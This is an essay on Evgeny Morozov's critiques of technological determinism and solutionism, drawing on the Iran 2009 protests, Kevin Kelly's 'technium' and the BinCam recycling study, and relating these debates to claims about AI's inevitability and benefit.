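# Evgeny Morozov's critiques of technological determinism and solutionism, and what they imply for AI

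## Who Morozov is and what he argues against

Evgeny Morozov (born 1984) is a writer and historian of science from Soligorsk, Belarus. For about fifteen years he has written about how people talk about technology, especially their habits of assuming that a technology has a fixed course and fixed effects, and of treating it as a cure for political or social problems. He studied at the American University in Bulgaria, lived in Berlin, and ran the new-media work of Transitions Online, a non-governmental organisation. He then held fellowships in the United States and wrote a blog for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. His first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), attacked the hope that the Internet would weaken authoritarian governments' control. His second, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), attacked Silicon Valley's plans to fix politics, education and private life with software and sensors.

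By the time the second book came out he had begun a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a May 2013 interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, he said he could get only so far by showing the harm that bad ideas about the Internet did in one field after another, and now wanted to find out where the ideas came from. The dissertation he finished in 2018, *A Bath of Continuous Sensations*, follows Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist who gave up family therapy for cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things) and later became an inventor and a Maoist. In 2019 Morozov founded The Syllabus, a service that scans thousands of journals, podcasts and video channels and uses machine learning to choose what its subscribers might read or watch, so he is hardly opposed to algorithms as such. Since 2023 he has written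 a series of essays on AI, and in one from that year he coined "AGI-ism" for the ideology that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is coming and will benefit everyone.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that its social effects follow from the technology itself. A person could accept either claim without the other. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) separate the two in their *Introductory essay* to the collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* because they think one is much worse than the other.

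As a theory of society, determinism is the view that technology causes social arrangements. The standard example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Before it, a horseman who swung a sword too hard risked falling off. The stirrup held him in place, so he could charge with the full weight of horse and rider behind the blow. This kind of fighting needed war horses, armour and years of training, which only a landed class of warriors could afford, and on White's account feudal society grew up to support that class. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks it may have had one, but only because trade had declined, leaving land as the one reliable source of wealth, and because rulers could seize land to give to knights. They still think determinists are asking a good question. Technology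 does change how people live together, but as one cause among several.

MacKenzie and Wajcman are much less patient with determinism as a theory of technology, the idea that technical change comes from outside society and follows its own path. The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued for it in 1922. They claimed that once the parts of an invention exist, somebody will put them together, so the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines. Their chief evidence was the large number of inventions that several people made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that these supposed duplicates often turn out to be different things.

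Their better argument uses a case from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure, then made wood alcohol by similar means, and finally petrol from coal. The American firm Du Pont also took up synthetic ammonia and wood alcohol, but did not find the step to petrol natural, though it looks natural from the chemistry alone. Du Pont had no customer like the German state, which wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off.

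MacKenzie and Wajcman concede that technical change "is made inevitable" when firms compete in a market or states fear defeat in war, a point that bears directly on AI. They attribute this pressure to the rivalry, not to the machines. They worry about determinism's effect on politics, since people who believe that technology just changes will ask how to adapt to it and never how to shape it. Morozov later called this resignation "technological defeatism".

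Determinists are usually classed as hard or soft, a distinction that comes from Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, who edited the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Conley's course notes, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, set it out in their introduction. Hard determinists locate the power to change society in the technology itself. Soft determinists grant technology real influence but see it as operating within social, economic, political and cultural conditions. White's account of the stirrup is hard, but it would become soft if it included the state of Frankish trade and the supply of land.

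Soft determinism is a broad category, and some contributors to the volume doubted that it was determinism at all. According to The Frailest Thing's review, *Does Technology Drive History?*, Bruce Bimber distinguished three things that people mean by determinism: that a society has let technical norms rule its decisions, that technologies have unintended consequences, or that law-like relations run from machines to social forms. Bimber considered only the third to be determinism proper, and he thought it implausible as a theory of history. Hughes proposed a compromise that he called "technological momentum". A young technical system is easy for its society to shape, but as it gathers investment, staff, habits and suppliers, it shapes society more and more. This is the most useful of these ideas for judging a claim that some technology has become unstoppable, because it makes the answer depend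 on how old and entrenched the system is.

The review also distinguishes determinism as a fact from determinism as a belief. Nineteenth-century Americans believed in it under the name of Progress and acted accordingly, whether or not it was true. Another contributor, Rosalind Williams, concluded that "not machines but people create technological determinism" and asked whose interests the belief served. Morozov's work largely examines such beliefs. He told Schüll that *To Save Everything, Click Here* was mostly a study of discourse, which is why it has so many quotations.

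### The view that social groups shape technology

The main rival to determinism came from the sociology of science. In their 1984 paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed studying machines as sociologists had begun to study scientific findings, by following the people who argued over them. They defined a social group as a set of people who give an artefact the same meaning. Interpretative flexibility means that different groups give it different meanings, so no design is simply the best one. Closure is the point at which the argument stops and one design comes to seem obvious.

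Their example was the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups around the high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, including its makers, the young athletes who rode it, women cyclists, and people who objected to cycling altogether. A ride that thrilled an athlete could look dangerous to someone else. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of UMSL lecture notes, Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. Then it turned out to be faster, which won over groups that its comfort had not. By about 1900, people understood a bicycle to have a diamond frame and air tyres.

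A determinist could fairly reply that the tyre was faster because of how rubber and air behave, and that no group negotiated this. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who broadly side with Pinch and Bijker, accept the point when they write that "a recalcitrant material world" also shapes the outcome. But the bicycle does show that the tyre's physical advantage did not decide the outcome until enough people cared about speed.

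In his review, *Evgeny Morozov's "To Save Everything, Click Here"*, Slee (2013) calls the book broadly social constructionist. He places Morozov with the critic Raymond Williams and against the theorist Marshall McLuhan, who saw media as a force in their own right. Morozov treats "the Internet" as something that needs explaining rather than as an explanation.

The constructionist approach has a weakness. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who holds that a technology's design can favour one political order over another, conceded around 2000 that constructionists were good at reconstructing past choices. But he found their concepts "distinctly impotent" on matters still open, and he noticed that nearly everyone outside their field still believed that people must scramble to catch up with technical developments. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, who quotes Winner in Technology and Society's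 *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), thinks that nothing fundamental has changed since. Anyone who applies Morozov's position to AI faces the same difficulty, because showing that petrol from coal depended on a customer does not show which present decisions about AI somebody could make differently.

### From the technological fix to solutionism

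Morozov's other target has more recent origins. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). Weinberg meant the term as praise. A technological fix uses technology to resolve a social problem with little change in social behaviour. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading a great many people to act differently, whereas a technical project, however expensive, needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg therefore suggested replacing social problems with technical ones.

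One of Weinberg's examples was water, which Californians and others in dry regions use more of than they have. A "social engineer", his name for someone who works on people's motives through law, education or organisation, would persuade or force them to use less, or to stay in the Middle West, where water is plentiful. Weinberg thought this slow and uncertain, and had his technologist ask what right any expert had to deny Americans their green lawns and swimming pools. He also rejected piping water in from elsewhere, because that took it from the people who lived there. He proposed removing the salt from sea water with cheap energy from very large nuclear reactors, which would supply water without taking anyone's share or requiring anyone to change their habits. He expected huge plants on the world's parched coasts within ten to twenty years.

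The essay is more modest than the phrase's later reputation suggests. Weinberg admitted that fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. His example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it could buy time. He was not always this cautious. He listed free air conditioners for black families in Watts, the Los Angeles district that had rioted in 1965, among the "really fanciful" fixes, yet Technology and Society's *Book Review* of a later study of such thinking records that he proposed an air-conditioning scheme for slum dwellers to President Johnson's science adviser. The phrase acquired a bad reputation during the 1970s, and it now usually means a cheap remedy that doesn't address the cause.

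Weinberg's essay observed that the availability of a "crisp and beautiful" technical solution helps people focus on the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available. Weinberg saw no harm in this, but Morozov considers it the central problem. He calls it solutionism, the recasting of complex social situations as well-defined problems that computation can solve. In a passage of *To Save Everything, Click Here* that Policy Options reprinted, he distinguishes his objection from the familiar complaint that quick fixes fail on hard problems. He writes that he disputes solutionists on "not their proposed solution but their very definition of the problem itself".

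Morozov borrowed the "unabashedly pejorative" term "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it meant a preference for monumental, narrow-minded answers to complex questions. The design theorist Michael Dobbins had used it to criticize planners who reach for the answer before they have finished asking the question. *Technological Solutionism* (Wüst, 2022) quotes this warning from Dobbins's urban design textbook, where it is headed "Beware of Solutionism". Morozov told Schüll that he came across the word while reading about architecture on a flight back to the United States, after he had written most of the book using the phrase "silicon mentality".

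World Wide Words' *Solutionism* (2013) found critical uses of the word that predate its use in planning. An American author warned against solutionism as flabby optimism in 1959, and during the Troubles in Northern Ireland the word was a term of abuse for people with facile answers. The closest precedent for Morozov's criticism dates from 1963, when D. M. Fox complained of a "technocratic solutionism" among experts who insist that problems have technical solutions even when the problems come from conflicts of ideas, values and interests. Morozov made nearly the same criticism fifty years later, but about computing.

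### Two claims about AI

Both halves of determinism appear in arguments about AI. The inevitability claim, that nobody can stop AI development or substantially redirect it, applies determinism as a theory of technology to AI. The benefit claim, that AI development is good by its nature, whoever controls it, is an optimistic form of determinism as a theory of society.

People have combined determinism and solutionism before. Zachary recalls that in the 1990s, enthusiasts for the World Wide Web believed its benefits were automatic and its spread inevitable, and anyone who opposed it did so at their own risk. He thinks talk about AI is still fatalistic but much less cheerful. He writes that nearly every influential American who discusses AI presents it as at some level out of control, so the most anyone proposes is "guardrails".

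Zachary's main example is less clear-cut than he makes it. In an October 2025 video, Senator Bernie Sanders took it as agreed that AI and robotics would transform the country, and said the disagreement was over "who will benefit from these changes and who will be hurt". Zachary reads this as determinism. But a large effect need not be a fixed one, and Sanders went on to call for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich, measures that make sense only if law can alter who gains. Sanders rejects the benefit claim outright and comes close to the inevitability claim without committing himself to it.

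A person can hold either claim and reject the other, because whether anyone can stop a technology is a separate question from whether it does good. A trade unionist may think AI unstoppable and ruinous, while an investor may think it beneficial but easy for regulators to stop. The two claims also need different evidence. To rebut the benefit claim, it is enough to find cases where the same kind of system helps or harms depending on who runs it. The inevitability claim is harder to rebut because it can rest on either of two grounds. If its defenders say that the technology has a logic of its own, the German petrol and the bicycle tyre are evidence against them. If they say that rival firms and rival states will not let one another stop, they are relying on a social cause, one that MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves accept, and a critique of technological determinism is not by itself enough to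 answer them.

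## Morozov against technological determinism

Morozov first made his case against determinism through a single event, the protests that followed Iran's presidential election in June 2009. After the government declared that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won re-election, hundreds of thousands of Iranians demonstrated, many of them believing the count was fraudulent. The opposition that formed around the losing candidate, Mir-Hussein Mousavi, called itself the Green Movement. Western commentators soon called the protests the "Twitter Revolution". Much of *The Net Delusion* grew out of the mismatch between that name and what Iranians were doing.

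### Twitter in Iran, June 2009

A few hours after the protests in Iran began, the *Atlantic* blogger Andrew Sullivan published a post titled "The Revolution Will Be Twittered". He later called Twitter "the critical tool for organizing the resistance in Iran". In *The Dark Side of Internet Freedom*, an extract from the book, Morozov complains that Sullivan quoted no evidence for this, and describes how the idea spread from blogs to the established press. Yochi Dreazen of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the revolution "would not happen without Twitter", and Daniel Schorr of National Public Radio credited the Internet with "turning a protest into a movement". Politicians were no more cautious. In *Techno-utopian fail*, Morozov recalls that Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, suggested that there could not be another Rwanda in the age of Twitter.

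The US State Department acted on the same belief. On 15 June Jared Cohen, an official there, emailed Twitter's executives and asked them to postpone planned maintenance, and they agreed. The maintenance would have taken the service offline for 90 minutes during the Iranian day, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Twitter stayed online for chaos*.

Few Iranians seem to have had accounts. Sysomos, a social media analytics firm, counted 19,235 users who gave their location as Iran, up from 8,654 in mid-May, according to its report as reposted by freedom4persia (2009). The larger figure is about one in 3,600 people in a country of more than seventy million. Morozov, writing in *Dissent* that autumn, put the number at under twenty thousand "before the protests". If he meant the larger figure, he misdated it, since Sysomos made that count in June, after the rush of interest had begun. The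 count also relied on the locations people typed into their profiles. NDN, a Washington think tank, reported at the time that sympathisers abroad were changing theirs to "Tehran", while cautious Iranians may have left the field blank, so the count could be too high or too low. Morozov's figure was still probably too high for the period he gave, and a lower one would strengthen his argument.

Other evidence supports this. *There Was No Twitter Revolution Inside Iran* (Sides, 2010) quotes the journalist Golnaz Esfandiari, who had looked at a list of three prominent accounts commenting on events in Tehran. One of the writers lived in the United States, one in Turkey, and the third, who specialised in urging people to take to the streets, in Switzerland. Activists told her they had used text messages, email and blog posts, and that word of mouth mattered most. Sullivan (2010), in *The Limits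 Of Twitter*, passed on her findings a year after announcing the revolution.

A small number of users does not prove a small effect, though. *Blogs and Bullets* (Aday, Farrell and colleagues, 2010), a study for the United States Institute of Peace, points out that a few motivated activists often start a movement, and that Twitter could have reached a wider public through them. It still judges Twitter's impact on the protests "almost certainly extremely modest". When Mousavi called for mass protests on 25 June, the call went out on Twitter, but the Persian services of the BBC and Voice of America also broadcast it, so nobody can separate the effects. Text messaging was more useful for organising, and the government switched it off for about two weeks.

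Nader Hashemi, a scholar of the Green Movement quoted in *How Social Media Can Shape a Protest Movement*, takes a more favourable view. He says that tools such as Twitter let organisers talk among themselves "without being detected" and get past the regime's information blockade. The first claim is hard to accept because Twitter messages were public by default. The second has better support. Iran had forced foreign correspondents out, and Aday and colleagues agree that Twitter and amateur video shaped what the outside world saw. But Twitter was one of several channels for getting information out. The man who filmed the killing of Neda Agha-Soltan, the young woman whose death became the best-known image of the protests, emailed the video to a friend, who forwarded it to Voice of America.

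Foreign attention also did little to help the protesters. Activists under a repressive government can sometimes win support abroad and get foreign governments to put pressure on their own. But the United States had almost no trade with Iran left to withhold, and coverage in American newspapers and blogs fell sharply when Michael Jackson died on 25 June.

The Iranian state used the same networks against the protesters. The Revolutionary Guard set up a website, Gerdab.ir, that showed photographs of protesters and asked the public to name them. Prosecutors in mass trials cited people's use of social networks against them. Morozov had worried in *Dissent* that secret services, which once tortured people to learn who their friends were, could now look on Facebook. He also thought that foreign sympathisers had made things worse. Some Americans attacked Iranian government news sites, which slowed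 the country's whole network and made it hard for protesters to upload their own pictures.

But there is also little evidence that these methods worked. Aday and colleagues found that Gerdab.ir attracted little interest, even from conservative bloggers, perhaps because few people wanted to be associated with a security service accused of torture. The Nation's *Can Egypt's Internet Movement Be Exported?* treats the site as a means of intimidation. That is a more plausible use for it, since fear of informers might keep a protester at home even if none came forward.

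Cohen's email did more certain harm. By overrating Twitter, he gave the Iranian regime a reason to call its own citizens foreign agents. State media presented his request as a "Twitter plot" by Hillary Clinton, then the US secretary of state. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was still citing it in a November 2013 speech as proof that the Americans had hoped to overthrow the Islamic Republic. The Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Briefing* (2017) says nobody has produced evidence that the protests were not home-grown.

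### Cyber-utopianism and Internet-centrism

Morozov once shared some of the enthusiasm. According to a profile in Mail & Guardian, he was among the first to speak of a "Twitter revolution", about protests in Moldova in April 2009, and began to have doubts when it emerged that Moldova, too, had few Twitter users. In *The Net Delusion*, he blames two habits of thought. The first is cyber-utopianism, a "naïve belief in the emancipatory nature of online communication" (quoted in *The New Net Delusion*, The New Atlantis), together with a refusal to admit its downside. The second is Internet-centrism, the habit of explaining social and political change by reference to "the Internet". It leads policymakers to answer every question about democratic change "by first reframing it in terms of the Internet" (quoted in Slee, 2011, *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*), before they consider the country where the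 change is supposed to happen.

In his posts, Sullivan was cyber-utopian because he expected Twitter to help the protesters rather than the police. He was also Internet-centric because he looked to Twitter for the explanation, even though Iran had an organised opposition that expected a rigged election and had prepared for one. A person can drop the first belief and keep the second. In the book's second chapter, *Texting Like It's 1989*, Morozov describes a conference of "cyber-dissidents" that George W. Bush hosted in Texas in 2010. Those attending admitted that dictators were active online too. They thought dictatorships would fall anyway, because they assumed that every society wants democracy and will move towards it once someone clears the obstacles, and they saw the Internet as the newest way to clear them.

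The same chapter traces this hope to memories of the Cold War. In a January 2010 speech on Internet freedom, Clinton said that "viral videos and blog posts are becoming the samizdat of our day", samizdat being the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around. Others compared China's system of online censorship, the Great Firewall, to the Berlin Wall. Morozov accepts that policymakers need metaphors, but this one leads those who believe it to expect that the dictatorship will collapse when the firewall does.

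Morozov thinks this prediction rests on a mistaken idea of how authoritarian states survive. Western optimists assume that a government censors because it is weak, so every banned page a citizen reads weakens it further. Morozov replies that many authoritarian governments give people much of what they want. Young Chinese download American television series because the state is content to let them. He also claims, without citing a survey, that for every blogger fighting the government, a hundred are satisfied with things as they are.

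Shirky had told an interviewer that Iran's was the first revolution transformed by social media. In Prospect's *The Twitter Revolution* he agreed completely that social media may not have triggered the Iranian protests of November 2009, but he conceded nothing else. He had also taken growing censorship as a sign that the regime was losing control. Morozov answered in Prospect that a government worried about revolution might slow the Internet simply because it was easy to do, and that the crowds had perhaps changed their slogans because the American president had changed. The Iranian case could not settle the dispute, because a government losing control and one merely taking precautions would have acted in much the same way.

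### Do networks favour dictators?

Morozov's attack on cyber-utopianism leaves him open to the charge of determinism. His argument that online networks don't inherently liberate people also implies that they don't inherently oppress them, yet his book's many cases of surveillance and propaganda can suggest that they do. The Internet Governance Project's *What Is Evgeny Morozov Trying to Prove* (2011) finds so many logical contradictions in the book that a reader could find support for that interpretation and many others. The American Prospect (2011) calls the book perhaps too pessimistic and cites Philip Howard's research on the Middle East, where the Internet helped citizens publicise official wrongdoing.

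Some of Morozov's sentences deserve the charge of determinism. He wrote in *Dissent* that a Twitter revolution is possible only where the state apparatus is "completely ignorant of the Internet", which is as sweeping a generalization as any of Sullivan's. But his stated premise is milder. As Slee notes, he wants to "salvage the Internet's promise" in the fight against authoritarianism, and he thinks the West must give up both habits of thought to do so. The consistent version of his view is that a network helps whoever is best placed to use it, and a state with a large security service, money and no courts to restrain it is often well placed. Design also matters, because police can read public messages and visible lists of friends more easily than encrypted ones. This view doesn't assume that the Internet has an inherent nature, and it leaves room for cases in which protesters are better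 placed.

Later research fits the conditional version better than either slogan. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, the dominant Russian social network, during the 2011 protests. VK spread first among its founder's fellow students, which gave their home cities a head start unrelated to local politics. A 10% increase in VK's reach in a city raised the number of protesters there by 19%, and also raised support for the government. They conclude that VK made protest easier to coordinate and did not turn people against the state. In *Repression in the Digital Age* (2024), Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government killed more selectively where people had Internet access, and more indiscriminately where it had cut them off.

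Governments have since come to rely on cutting people off from the Internet. The digital rights group Access Now reported in February 2025 that it had counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries during 2024, the most it had recorded in a year. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and within a week young protesters, already angry about corruption, had forced the prime minister to resign. In January 2026 Iran's government, facing its largest protests in years, shut off almost all Internet access and put them down with great violence. Both governments restricted the network in much the same way, and the outcomes depended on how far each was willing and able to use force.

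### "The Internet" and the new epoch

*The Net Delusion* argued that people misjudged the Internet's effects, whereas *To Save Everything, Click Here* argues that it is a mistake to attribute effects to "the Internet" at all. Morozov puts the phrase in quotation marks throughout the second book. He told Schüll that the problem is how people group many different technologies "under the umbrella of the 'Internet'" and then assume that they share one autonomous dynamic, which should guide how everyone understands and governs them. Tormey, in *Simon Tormey reviews 'To Save Everything, Click Here' by Evgeny Morozov*, finds his irritation at this "quite palpable".

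A search engine, an encrypted messaging service and a network of police cameras all send data by the same protocols, but they have different owners and users and fall under different laws. When people speak of them as one thing, they treat a rule for any of them as an attack on all of them. A regulator who wants to limit what a search company stores must then first answer the charge of breaking the Internet.

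Internet-centrism also comes with a story about history. La Vie des idées (2014) reports that Morozov treats it as one of the "metanarratives" of the age, spread by American writers including Shirky, Jeff Jarvis and Kevin Kelly. In that story, digital networks have opened an epoch as different from the last as the age of print was from the age of manuscripts. Morozov replies that people have made such claims before. He had already noted that enthusiasts credited fax and Xerox machines with revolutionary powers in 1989, modems and laptops in 1999, and blogs and Twitter in 2009. He also objects to the comparison with print. Its defenders rely on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who presented the printing press as an agent of change in its own right. But the historian Adrian Johns has argued that early printed books were unreliable, and that printers, booksellers and readers had to work for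 generations to make people trust them.

The claim has political consequences. If the epoch is new, then existing law and institutions belong to the old one, and their defenders have failed to notice that the world has moved on. Yet Morozov's own argument also depends on something having changed. When Schüll asked whether people had not always been inclined to solve problems with technology, he answered that "clearly something has changed", since sensors and smartphones had made possible solutions that did not exist fifteen years earlier. He can accept this change and still reject the claim of a new epoch, because a new device in a hospital may raise new questions about medicine while the old ones still apply.

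Schüll pressed Morozov on another inconsistency. His book is full of devices that shape how people behave, yet he insists that technologies are the consequence of ideologies, not their cause. Morozov replied that he had included the gadgets partly because nobody would buy a book without them. His answer is candid but doesn't meet the objection, which a soft determinist could meet more easily.

### Kelly's case for a technology with wants

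Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the most ambitious case for the opposing view in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argues that all technologies, along with the knowledge and practices around them, form a self-reinforcing system, the technium, which has tendencies of its own. He attributes these tendencies to the whole system, not to single gadgets. Morozov sets out the argument in *A Severe Maverick Complex*, published in The New Republic, and reports Kelly's comparison with markets. Kelly reasons that since people readily accept that a market can "want" something that none of its buyers and sellers wants, they should accept the same of technology.

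Kelly's best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Kelly adds the light bulb, for which historians have found 23 inventors before Edison. If inventions depended on individual geniuses, such coincidences would be rare. Kelly draws a parallel with evolution, which has produced eyes many times in unrelated animals because the physics of light allows only a limited number of ways to see.

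Kelly also argues that technologies seldom die. He took a page of farm tools from a mail-order catalogue of the 1890s and found that somebody still made every item on it. He thinks bans only postpone a technology. But he does not think everything is fixed. In a later book, *The Inevitable* (2016), he wrote that telephony was inevitable but the iPhone was not.

Morozov's complaint about "the Internet" applies even more strongly to Kelly's technium, which groups ploughs with search engines and credits them with one direction. Kelly's comparison of the technium to a market also works against him, because it implies that people can govern the technium. Markets do produce results that nobody intended, but property law, contracts and regulators determine what a market rewards, and when legislators change those rules, the market rewards something else.

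Simultaneous invention supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kelly draws from it. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that the supposed duplicates often turn out to be different things. This weakens his list of examples but does not refute it, since Bell's and Gray's telephone designs really were similar. But their society shaped what both men were working on. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, because telegraph companies would pay well for that. Their case shows that inventors with the same knowledge and customers will often arrive at similar inventions, but not what would have happened without those customers. The list also omits inventions that people could have made but did not, because nobody can count them. The evidence therefore makes it likely that some device will appear once the knowledge and the demand exist, but does little to predict its form,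 owners or uses. Kelly accepts much of this when he distinguishes telephony from the iPhone.

### From "it exists" to "we must adapt"

Morozov rejects three separate inferences, which fail for different reasons. One is inferring a tool's effects from the tool itself. Commentators made this mistake about Iran, where Twitter could publicise a killing to people abroad and also help the police at home. Correcting it requires evidence about who was using the tool and under what government.

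Inferring that a technology will stay because it exists confuses survival with importance. The farm tools in Kelly's catalogue are still on sale, but hardly any farmers depend on them. A society can drop a technology from general use even if it survives in that sense. Governments did this with leaded petrol, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Lead additives were cheap and worked well in engines, and people still know how to make them.

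Technological defeatism, as Morozov calls it, adds the conclusion that because a technology is here to stay, people can only change their habits and norms to suit it. The examples in Morozov's second book concern privacy. Slee picks out Kelly's remark that privacy is "mostly an illusion", though people may have as much as they will pay for, and the journalist Farhad Manjoo's warning to be suspicious of a date who has no Facebook profile. Manjoo's advice treats using a company's product as evidence of good character, so people who never agreed to join are expected to explain why.

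Even if a technology were inevitable, it would not follow that societies can't control how it is used. Cars were probably bound to come once there were light engines and good roads, but governments still imposed speed limits and driving tests, and closed some streets to them. Kelly would agree with some of this, since he wants people to try new technologies, watch what they do and steer them towards better uses. But he regards a ban as a delay, while Morozov wants refusal to remain possible. Neither position answers the argument from rivalry, which defenders of the AI race rely on more than on anything like Kelly's technium.

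Morozov has himself found it hard to avoid adapting. He told Schüll that he had bought a safe with a timed lock and shut his phone and Internet cable in it so that he could write, along with the screwdrivers he might have used to open it. She asked whether this wasn't the kind of private fix he criticised in others. He conceded that the safe did nothing about the companies that had made it necessary, and compared it to a gated community for one person. He defended it by saying that he spent the time it saved him on writing against such solutions.

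## Morozov against solutionism

In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov criticizes solutions ranging from smart toothbrushes to plans for remaking universities. He thinks most of them go wrong when their makers decide what the problem is, before anybody has built anything.

### From a situation to a problem

In the introduction that Policy Options reprinted, Morozov says solutionists look for problems with "definite, computable solutions" and see social life as a set of processes that the right algorithm could optimise. Obesity, which he accepts as a real problem, is an example. What people eat depends on prices, advertising, working hours, what the nearest shop sells, and the pleasure of eating. A solutionist instead describes obesity as a problem of information, in which people take in more calories than they burn because they don't keep count. That description covers only the few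 quantities that a phone and a wristband can record. People who use an app to track them may well log their meals and walk further, but this approach overlooks advertising and working hours, as well as the question of whether ignorance was the cause. Morozov told Schüll that the food industry can profit from this, because companies that print calorie counts on their products feel relieved of any duty to cut the sugar.

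Each step in this chain can be taken honestly and looks reasonable to the person taking it, which makes the whole chain hard to object to. It is also why Morozov does not base his case on the tool failing. He expects many of these solutions to work, but thinks that by the time the problem is "solved" it "becomes something else entirely".

*Silicon Valley's 'solutionism' issues appear to be scaling* (Howard, 2014) quotes a shorter definition from Morozov, who calls solutionism a pathology that recognises problems only if they are "solvable" with "a nice and clean technological solution at our disposal". This adds a motive, since people who already have a tool look for a use for it. Morozov's example is the futurist Ayesha Khanna, who described smart contact lenses that could remove homeless people from the wearer's sight. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technological Fixes* goes further and describes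 the solutionist as someone who invents a problem, passes it off as real and urgent, and then proposes to fix it with technology.

These versions cover different cases. Homelessness is a real problem that Khanna's lenses would leave unchanged. Forgetting, another of Morozov's examples, may not be a problem at all. His introduction allows for both kinds, and he names climate change, obesity and declining trust in politics among the things that "demand immediate action". The subtitle of the British edition, *Technology, Solutionism, and the Urge to Fix Problems that Don't Exist*, refers only to the second kind. The first kind matters more, because most of the schemes he attacks address real problems.

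In a case from The Wilson Quarterly, Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that people in rich countries knew and cared little about the rest of the world. He suggested that Facebook recommend distant strangers to its users for a friendly chat. Morozov replied that Zuckerman had mistaken a lack of interest for a lack of connection, and so had overlooked the political and psychological reasons, such as xenophobia, why people keep their circle small.

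### The bin that took photographs

Of the many gadgets in Morozov's book, BinCam is the one worth examining in detail, because its designers published what happened when people lived with it. Computer scientists at Newcastle University announced it in June 2011, in *BinCam: We've bin watching you!*, as a way to get students to recycle using a camera phone, Facebook and competition.

A smartphone on the underside of a kitchen bin's lid photographs the contents each time the lid closes and uploads the picture to a Facebook application, where everyone in the study can see it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, then count the total items, the recyclable items and the food items in the picture. The application turns these counts into a weekly league. A household's tree gains a leaf for each 10% drop in recyclable items from the week before, and a gold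 bar for each 10% drop in food items.

Morozov complained to Schüll that to play this game well "you don't actually need to know why recycling is a good idea", only that points are good.

The scoring rules support Morozov's criticism in ways he did not mention. The camera records only the refuse bin, so a bottle kept out of it counts as a success wherever it ends up, and the students also had bins in their bedrooms. There is no sign that anyone cheated, but the scoring could not distinguish a recycled bottle from one left under a desk. Because scores depend on change from week to week, a household that sorted its rubbish carefully from the start can gain little. The designers had a sensible reason for this rule, since the households differed in size, but the league still measured improvement in one bin and not what happened to all of a household's waste.

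The designers were less naive than Morozov's remark suggests. Comber and Thieme (2012), in *Designing beyond habit*, treat bad recycling as largely a matter of habit, so the designers wanted to interrupt people and make them think about what they were throwing away. Thieme, Comber and colleagues (2012), in *We've bin watching you*, say they wanted reflection on waste to become "a playful and shared group activity" and were also exploring guilt as a source of change. Whatever one thinks of using guilt, this aim differs from training people to collect points.

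Comber and Thieme put the bins into four shared households, with 22 young adults in total, for five weeks. The participants already thought recycling was important, and their attitudes did not change, but they became more aware of what they threw away. The click of the camera a few seconds after the lid closed, an accident of the design, contributed most to this. One student said the click made him wonder whether he had used the right bin, though he left the rubbish where it was. Another noticed much more paper in the recycling. Several felt guilty, and some began reading the labels on packaging and realised they did not know the local rules.

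They also found obstacles that a league table could not remove. Their outdoor recycling container sometimes filled up within a day, but collectors emptied it only every two weeks. The household that tried composting found it disgusting. Comber and Thieme admit that more awareness does not necessarily lead to better recycling, and their evidence for any improvement comes from the students' own reports.

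In *BinCam*, Comber, Thieme and colleagues (2013) report a second trial, which lasted six weeks in six student houses. They had stopped using the paid online workers because of their "poor precision", and project staff tagged the pictures instead. A year earlier, Comber and Thieme had called the crowd's work robust. Of the 32 students who finished the trial, seven never opened the Facebook application, and most of the others lost interest after two weeks. One student accounted for about 38% of all activity on the application. He looked at 2,124 pictures of rubbish, mostly in one sitting, to win achievement points and overtake a rival in another house, which illustrates Morozov's critique well.

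But one student in the same trial, disturbed by the food she was throwing away, began cooking smaller portions and eating food before it went off. She had thought about the problem and dealt with the part of its cause that she could control. Another student blamed the university for not supplying a compost bin.

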